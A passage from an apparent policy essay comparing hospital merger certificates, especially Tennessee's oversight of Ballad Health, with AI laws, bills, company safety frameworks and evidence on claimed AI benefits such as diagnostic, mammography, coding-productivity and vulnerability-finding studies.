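*Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) compared seven certified mergers with 44 that had no such conditions. The sample excludes Mission and Benefis, which merged too early to be included. Over the first four years, prices at the certified hospitals ended up 7.3% lower than at similar hospitals that had not merged, while prices after the other mergers were 6% higher. So the price limits kept prices down while they were in force.

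But the share of patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.8 percentage points at the certified hospitals, from an average of 13.8%, and by 0.5 points after the other mergers. That difference could be due to chance, but the certified hospitals did clearly worse for heart attacks and heart failure.

Chun and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Suppose treating a patient costs a hospital $8,000 and the state caps the price at $10,000. Each extra patient who comes because the care is good earns the hospital a $2,000 profit. If the cap falls to $9,000, the profit falls to $1,000, so the hospital has less reason to spend money on better care. A monopoly has even less reason, because its patients have nowhere else to go. States can check prices much more easily than quality, so hospitals save money by lowering quality.

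The study values the lower prices at $551 million a year and the lost lives at $575 million, but the two figures use different baselines. The first compares certified mergers with unregulated ones, and the second compares them with no merger at all. No merger is the better baseline for both, because the FTC would probably have challenged these deals. On that basis, the price saving falls to roughly $300 million and the certificates look clearly harmful. Seven mergers are still a small sample, and the result depends on the value the study assigns to a life.

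### What Ballad Health promised and delivered

The largest certified merger created Ballad Health in January 2018. It combined the two main hospital systems in a mostly rural area of Tennessee and Virginia, and most of the region's 1.1 million people now have no other hospital company nearby. According to KFF Health News' *These Appalachia Hospitals Made Big Promises to Gain a Monopoly*, Ballad agreed to limit price increases, meet dozens of quality targets, provide a set amount of charity care and invest $308 million over ten years in the region's health.

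Ballad stayed within its promised price limits in the year to June 2025 and had met most of its spending commitments, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026). The main exception was mental health and addiction services, where its spending was still about $4 million behind.

Ballad's record on quality is much worse. In the year to June 2022, it missed 61 of 75 targets, including some for infections and deaths from heart failure. KFF Health News later reported that its charity care fell short by about $191 million over five years. Ballad blames the pandemic for the quality problems. It says charity care fell short because changes to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, left fewer patients in need of charity.

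The pandemic explains only part of the decline. The share of patients who would recommend their Ballad hospital fell from 73.7% in 2017 to 68.3% in 2019, before the pandemic began. The share was 60.5% in 2025, well after the worst of the pandemic. Some medical results improved. For example, the rate of pressure ulcers (bedsores) fell by more than 80%.

Ballad's chief executive, Alan Levine, says the merger probably prevented at least three hospitals from closing. That could be the most valuable benefit, but it depends on what would have happened without the merger. The FTC says hospitals seeking certificates usually had enough money to carry on alone. Dennis Barry, who monitored Ballad for the state, called the merger "an experiment" and thought nobody would ever know whether it had been a good idea.

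A comparison group matters for the smaller claims too. In the Tennessee counties that Ballad serves, the share of mothers who smoked during pregnancy fell from about 25% in 2014 to 8.9% in 2024. In similar counties it fell from 22.6% to 8.0%, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without Ballad.

### How the state lowered the pass mark

Tennessee has never found that Ballad failed. It repeatedly waived the charity care requirement, and in 2022 it let Ballad resume opposing applications to open rival facilities. KFF Health News' *Ballad Health's Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* reports that a new agreement in 2025 reduced the score needed to show a "clear and convincing" public benefit from 85 out of 100 to 70. Ballad can get up to 20 points just for handing over data. The state can add five more at its discretion, so a score of 65 before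 that addition could be enough.

The same agreement raised quality's share of the score from 20% to 40% according to the state, or from 5% to 32% according to KFF. But the state reset the quality targets and will not publish the new ones until 2027. It also gave no score for the year ending June 2025, but still concluded that the merger benefited the public.

The state may have been lenient with Ballad because the strongest penalty available was too drastic to use. Ballad Health's *Fifth Amended and Restated TOC Governing the COPA* (2026), which sets the terms of its certificate, provides for a "Plan of Separation". But the merged company has closed or downgraded some units because another of its hospitals offered the same service, so splitting it up would leave gaps in services. A regulator whose only options are to accept a poor result or break up the region's hospitals will usually accept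 the poor result.

### The dispute over ending Ballad's oversight

Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026) ends the certificate on 30 June 2028. The price limits will continue for up to five more years under the state attorney general, and Ballad will pay for the supervision. The limits will end sooner if a new acute care hospital opens in the area. The bill sets no minimum size for that hospital, so a single small one could free Ballad from the limits everywhere.

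The FTC (2026) had opposed the merger and generally wants states to repeal their certificate laws, but it warned against this bill. It argued that ending supervision while Ballad still has no competitor is in many ways the "worst possible outcome for patients". The hospitals avoided antitrust law when they merged and would then escape state regulation as well.

According to Healthcare Dive, state senator Rusty Crowe argued in late March, shortly before the FTC's warning, that without the certificate Ballad would again be subject to state and federal monopoly laws. Ballad said the decision belonged to the legislature, which had created the certificate law. Crowe is right that the authorities could still sue Ballad for abusing its position, but the FTC doubts that anyone could restore the competition that the merger ended. The FTC's study of Ballad, announced in 2019, was still unfinished when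 it issued the warning.

Legislators did accept one of the FTC's suggestions. The final bill, which became law on 18 May 2026, exempts new acute care hospitals in Ballad's area from the certificate of need, a state permit that hospitals normally need before they can open. The exemption removes a legal barrier to competition, but a rival would still have to build a hospital in a poor, mostly rural region.

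Other states have kept using temporary supervision for permanent mergers. In November 2025, Indiana let the only two acute care hospitals in one county merge. Many of the hospitals' commitments end after a set number of years, according to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*. In Minnesota, Sanford and North Memorial completed a merger after agreeing to ten years of state oversight (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sanford-North Memorial deal closes after systems ink oversight agreement*).

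Expiry has opposite effects for the shipping exemption and the Tennessee certificate. When the shipping exemption expired, the shipping lines lost their protection and had to justify their cooperation again. When Ballad's certificate expires, it will lose its antitrust protection but keep its monopoly, and the state will lose most of its control.

### Who should pay for monitoring

A regulator that permits a risky AI system on conditions will need money to check that the developer meets them for as long as the permission lasts. Public funding may not last that long. Soon after West Virginia approved a hospital merger in 2016, its legislature halved the budget of the agency responsible for supervising it and removed the people who had evaluated the application.

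It makes sense for the developer to pay for monitoring, since it profits from the release, but it should not choose the monitor or decide what the monitor examines. Legislators could require an upfront fee that covers the whole monitoring period, so that neither a budget cut nor a dissatisfied developer can end it early.

The monitor should also count only what the developer adds. If Ballad spends less than a baseline amount on existing services, Tennessee deducts the shortfall from the new spending it credits to Ballad, as the Tennessee Department of Health (2024) did for rural health. If an AI developer promised hospitals free access, the monitor could likewise exclude hospitals that already had it.

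### What should trigger withdrawal

The permission should list the triggers from the start. They could include a missed deadline for a study of benefits, a study that finds no benefit, or a serious incident. A later change that helps the developer should go through the same public process as the original permission. Otherwise, the regulator may lower the pass mark, as Tennessee did.

When a developer hasn't supplied the required evidence, letting its permission expire is usually better than having the regulator withdraw it. If permission ends after two years unless the developer has proved the benefit, a developer that delays loses money instead of making more. The regulator also needs milder penalties, such as a limit on new users, because it may be unwilling to impose a complete ban.

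Speed matters more for limiting harm. Suppose a system causes €2 million of harm a month, and the regulator takes six months to notice. If the system stays in use during a three-year dispute over withdrawal, the total harm is €84 million. If the regulator can suspend the system within a month of noticing and resolve the dispute afterwards, the total is €14 million. A mistaken suspension would lose the developer income, so the developer should get a prompt hearing.

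### When nobody can undo the permission

All of this assumes that the regulator can stop the deployment. With hosted access it usually can, because the developer can switch the model off, but people keep what they have already learned from it. Hospitals may also have come to depend on the model, much as Tennessee depends on Ballad, so a regulator should require a fallback before that happens.

An expiry date does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because the copies still work after the permission ends. A fine or a deposit might make developers more careful beforehand, but neither would retrieve a copy. Published weights are therefore harder to control than a completed merger. Tennessee could pass another law to regulate Ballad, which is still a single company, but no regulator could supervise everyone who has downloaded a model. A developer that wants to publish weights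 should have to prove the benefit before the release.

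## What AI laws and company policies now make developers prove

Outside medicine, the AI rules in force in the EU and the United States rarely require developers to prove that a system has benefits, before or after release. Most require developers to show that the system is safe enough, or only to publish how they decide whether it is.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats a system as high-risk if it helps decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The provider, usually the developer, must be able to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of these systems, the provider assesses compliance itself.

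A firm that sells a hiring tool must therefore test it for accuracy and bias, but doesn't have to show that employers who use it choose better people. The Act doesn't define "acceptable", so the firm could argue that a useful tool justifies more risk, but mostly the firm itself would judge that argument.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys.

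Once the duties apply, benefits will count in one unusual situation, when a national authority is asked to allow a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is finished. The authority will be able to do so for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. The request must be justified, and the permission lasts only while the assessment continues.

### An exemption test for police cameras

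The part of the Act most like Article 101 applies to police forces, not developers. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the police from using live face recognition in public places, except where it is "strictly necessary" for one of a few purposes. These include finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack and locating a suspect in certain serious crimes.

The police have the burden of proof. Before using the system, they must normally get permission from a court or an independent authority, which must be satisfied "on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate. The police must consider how much harm not using the system would cause, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. The permission must also limit the time, the place and the people they are looking for. A request to search one railway station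 for six hours for a missing child might be approved, but a request to scan a whole city for a month almost certainly would not.

This covers most of what an exemption test needs: a prohibition, a specific benefit, a comparison with not using the system, and a limit on how much of the forbidden conduct the benefit can justify. In an emergency, the police can start using the system before they have authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

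### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can rebut this presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Otherwise the developer has to assess and reduce the risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not.

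Most leading developers rely on a voluntary code of practice from 2025 to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter defines its own levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains why it considers a given level acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, and must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The code doesn't require the developer to prove that a model has benefits or that they reach the people at risk, though the developer could mention benefits when it defends its criteria.

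### Early access and a forced withdrawal in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* treats the benefits of AI as given, and opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme for early government access. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that the government would get access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

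Formally, the order did not require developers to prove anything. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026).

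That commentary and the Center for American Progress, a think tank much further to the left, both call the result de facto licensing. They are right that Anthropic had the burden of proof, because its models stayed offline while officials remained unconvinced. But a normal licensing system also tells applicants what they have to prove. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

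Developers therefore don't know what standard of proof they must meet or whether benefits count. The classified test measures hacking ability, which suggests that benefits don't count. Even if Anthropic had shown that Fable helped millions of people, that would not have answered the government's concern.

A White House task force has also told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

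### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute, but as of early December it has enacted none of the three serious proposals. Hashim and colleagues explain that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Its timing is closest to that of merger control, but its purpose is to keep dangerous models off the market, not to make developers prove a model's benefits.

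The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" on safety before wide use. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

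Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act explicitly weighs benefits in its text. Its original version required enough risk mitigation to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed this version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The same benchmark had appeared in June in a much longer draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American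 AI Act* (2026).

This is a total-benefit rule like Canada's old efficiencies defence. It has no fair-share condition, so gains to a developer's customers could justify danger to everyone else. It also has no indispensability condition. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $2 billion a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model passes. Even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, the developer could meet the benchmark without it.

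The word "anticipated" is also a weakness. If only 40% of the forecast benefits appeared, they would be worth $800 million, and the model should have failed the test. The definition doesn't require trials or any other particular kind of evidence, even though claimed benefits often fall short.

Under the July bill, private verifiers licensed by the government would apply this benchmark. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Verifiers would have a reason to be careful, since they could lose their licence if models they had approved fell short, but also a reason to be lenient, since developers would choose which verifier to hire. People harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than the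 bill set for proving the benefits.

In an emergency, the government would bear the burden of proof. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Unless the Secretary made a new finding, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could then deploy the model again. These limits would protect developers from an indefinite ban like the one Anthropic might have faced in June, but they would leave the public exposed to the risk if the evidence was still unclear on day 90.

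Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

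The California law requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which Sen. Scott Wiener's office released before the governor signed the bill. A company breaks the law if it lies about its protocols or ignores them, but the state would have to prove that in court. The company doesn't have to prove that its protocols are good enough or that its model is useful.

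The definitions also exclude much harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws require a catastrophic risk to involve a "single incident". If a model contributed to a thousand deaths in separate incidents, those deaths might not count.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. One of the failed bills was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. American courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by weighing it against the benefits of the conduct, so they might have considered a model's benefits under SB 1047 even though the bill didn't mention them.

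### Medical devices

American medical device law does require proof of benefit, at least in principle. For the riskiest devices, the maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The device must produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients to count as effective, and its probable health benefits must outweigh its probable risks for it to count as safe. The patients who bear the risk usually also get the benefit, so sharing the two fairly is less of a problem than it is for an AI biology model.

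Most makers of AI devices take an easier route, which is to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker may need to supply test results, but often doesn't have to show that patients do better.

The FDA's public list had more than 1,300 AI devices by the end of 2025, and around 96% had come through this route. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's published summaries for 691 of them and found that fewer than 1% reported what happened to patients.

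Showing that a device is accurate is enough in some cases, such as software that measures the size of a heart chamber more quickly, where a trial that followed patients for years would cost far more than it was worth. Relying on accuracy is a bigger problem for software that sets the order in which doctors read scans, because reading a scan sooner may not help anyone.

Approving products for being equivalent to earlier ones can also let standards fall over time. Suppose the original device finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA decides that a successor that finds 88% is close enough. If the FDA compares each new device only with the one before, the fifth successor could find 80%. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it let developers justify a new model by its similarity to an approved one, and the problem would be worse if nobody had shown that the earlier model was beneficial.

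### What the companies require of themselves

Company frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California law and the EU code both oblige developers to follow the frameworks they have written. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start by identifying dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

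The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tests whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI discloses the change publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The competitor's release would also reduce the benefit of releasing OpenAI's model, but the framework includes no step for calculating that reduction.

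Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body decides whether the argument succeeds.

Anthropic comes closest to publicly weighing risks against benefits. Under the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in February 2026, it publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and explains its reasons for going ahead, which can include the models' benefits to people. Outside experts review some of these reports. But the policy doesn't require a controlled study of the benefits, and Anthropic makes the final decision.

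All three companies probably weigh benefits in practice. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it was judging that the benefits of their defensive work justified the risk, and that the benefits of a general release did not. That judgment may have been a good one, but Anthropic would also earn money from the model, and it didn't have to convince anyone representing the people at risk.

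Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The third version made that commitment conditional, partly on the grounds that pausing alone would leave less careful developers ahead. An agreement between laboratories could solve this problem, but competition law might hinder it.

### An agreement to hold back

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Under the proposal, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

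If the laboratories signed such an agreement and applied it in Europe, they could violate Article 101, whose ban expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a protection, the laboratories would be holding back a danger, but that difference would probably matter most at the exemption stage, where they would have to prove that they met all four conditions.

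The benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe, and the laboratories would have to show that the limit directly causes that reduction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (December 2026) offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a model could stay within a perplexity-based limit and still be dangerous, which would make the benefit much harder to prove.

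The fair-share condition might be easier to meet than usual, because the customers who would lose access to more capable models are also among the people a catastrophe would harm. As with cleaner fuel, and unlike sustainably grown cotton, the buyers live where the benefit arrives. But the benefit is hard to measure. Suppose a limit on perplexity costs Europeans €9 billion a year in delayed products, and a catastrophe would cost them €9 trillion. The agreement breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. No one has a reliable way to show that the limit would achieve even that small reduction.

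To prove indispensability, the laboratories could argue that a laboratory that stopped alone would lose its customers to the others. Anthropic's change of policy is some evidence for this. They would also have to explain why shared safeguards without a limit on capability would not work as well, and they could not add unnecessary terms, such as a common price. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, even an industry-wide sustainability agreement may meet the last condition if the firms still compete vigorously on something important. By the same reasoning, laboratories that kept to the capability limit could compete on price, reliability and privacy.

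American law gives competitors less room to defend an agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety and left that question to Congress. AI laboratories that agreed to slow down for safety would risk having the same defense rejected.

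Congress has made narrower exceptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust liability when they shared information about cyber threats. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a July bill that would help AI laboratories share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. Neither measure was designed for an agreement to limit what the laboratories build.

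It would be safer for the government to set the limit itself, because firms that obey a legal requirement are not making an agreement. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require developers to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

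Until a government acts, a developer that wants to release a more dangerous model in Europe doesn't have to prove that anyone will benefit, though developers that agree to wait may have to. The table compares this case with the other rules.

| Rule | Who has the burden | Safety or benefit | Standard | For whose good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider | Safety | Remaining risk is acceptable | People the system affects |
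| EU police face recognition | Police | Benefit | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Victims and the public, weighed against everyone's rights |
| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | Safety | Criteria the developer sets and justifies | The public |
| US early access and export controls | Developer, in practice | Safety, mainly from hacking | Unpublished | National security |
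| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer | Safety | Approval before release | The public |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill), routine assessment | Developer, through a licensed verifier | Both | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Everyone, added together |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill), emergency order | Government | Danger | Imminent catastrophic risk | The public |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer | Safety | Government safety standards | The public |
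| State laws | State, if it alleges a violation | Neither | Company publishes and follows its own framework | The public |
| US medical devices | Maker | Both | Reasonable assurance, or equivalence to an older device | Patients |
| Company frameworks | Company's own staff | Safety | The company's own thresholds | The public, as the company sees it |
| Agreement between laboratories (Article 101) | Laboratories | Benefit | All four conditions | The customers it restricts |

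## What is known about the benefits AI developers claim

Few rules require AI developers to prove a benefit, so developers mostly decide for themselves what evidence to publish. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how close each comes to showing that the people at risk benefit.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The system can do a task with a known answer | Whether it can do a whole job |
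| Simulated task | It can do a whole job in artificial conditions | Whether real people would do better with it |
| Controlled trial with real users | People do better with it than without it | Whether the result holds elsewhere and for newer systems |
| Measured outcome after release | Something improved in ordinary use | Whether the system caused the improvement |
| Outcome for people who aren't customers | Outsiders at risk are better off | Whether the system caused it, unless there is a good comparison group |

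The order reflects closeness, not quality. A well-run trial is much better evidence of what the AI caused than a careless count after release.

Benchmarks are at the top of the table because they are the least direct evidence of a benefit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding security flaws in software. Language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A higher test score doesn't make anyone's software safer, and it is also evidence of danger, because attackers look for flaws too.

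### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

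Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated patients, using 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group of more ordinary emergency cases. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

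The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. MAI-DxO did 3.8 times as well as doctors who couldn't look anything up, but 2.3 times as well as doctors who could. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported that an earlier version did more than four times as well as experienced physicians. The new study also compared the system with individual physicians, but hospitals would often give such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

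Even a fair comparison would not show a benefit to patients. In 100 of the hard cases, the system would get about 47 more diagnoses right than a doctor with references. If doctors accepted half of those additional diagnoses and half of the diseases in the accepted ones were treatable, about 12 patients would be better off.

The system could also cause harm that wouldn't show up in the hard cases, because they all have unusual diagnoses. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare disease. At the rates in the study, the system would identify about eight of them and a doctor about four. But if it also suspected a rare disease in 5% of the other 990, about 50 people would have unnecessary tests.

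Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, in which real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This is the right next step, although comparing assessments can't show whether patients recover sooner.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In 2021 and 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software sorted the scans into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

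*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main results in January 2026. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 cancers against 93.

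The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, has publicised that figure, as Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* reports. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the trial's margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's designers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test.

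The trial has better evidence for two other benefits. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier results in which AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. None of these results shows that fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm.

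The MASAI trial is close to what an exemption test would require. It compared AI with the usual alternative, measured what happened to the women who bore the risk, and found that AI clearly reduced the clinics' workload. The women were probably no worse off. But the main result came almost five years after the first woman joined, and by then a developer would have replaced most AI models several times. The workload result was available in 2023, so a regulator could have given temporary permission on that evidence while waiting for the cancer figures.

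### Programmers who thought they were faster

A trial in early 2025 shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on what users say. The research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

The programmers in METR's study took 19% longer when they could use AI. Domenic, one of the participants, gives the margin of error as roughly 2% to 40% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%. If METR had only surveyed them, it would have reported a large benefit.

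That result is out of date, because today's models are far better than those of early 2025. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to measure the change, but concluded that the data were unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the estimated benefit too small.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes half of all programmers 40% faster and the other half 10% faster, for an average of 25%. If four-fifths of the first group refuse to join the trial, the average among those who join is only 15%.

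*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made the participants 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to save a lot of time. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR didn't conclude there was an 18% gain, though others have claimed one based on its update. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

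The refusals are some evidence that programmers value AI, but participants in the first trial also valued it while it was slowing them down. A regulator that wants a controlled trial should therefore require it before release, or at least before users depend on the system.

Faster programming doesn't necessarily benefit the public. Dubach (2026), in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, notes that DORA, a research programme on software teams, has linked AI use to both faster delivery and less stable software. Customers get new features sooner, but the software may fail more often.

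### A head start for defenders

The best-documented benefit claim for a model with a risky capability concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model is very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

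Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the most informative example because figures are available from before the project. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* reports that security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. In February and March, when Mozilla was using an older Anthropic model, it made about 65 fixes a month. The article attributes about 230 of April's fixes to Mythos Preview. So the older model helped, but the risky one seems to have added much more.

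It is hard to tell how much of such gains comes from the model. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. They were much less sure about its practical advantage in finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. A company that doubles its search effort and finds twice as many flaws may have gained nothing from the new model.

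Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while the main danger is that someone will exploit them. The evidence was therefore stronger for the danger than for the benefit, which is awkward for a benefit test. Exploiting flaws also helps defenders somewhat, because they can use a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing soon.

### Reports, fixes and prevented attacks

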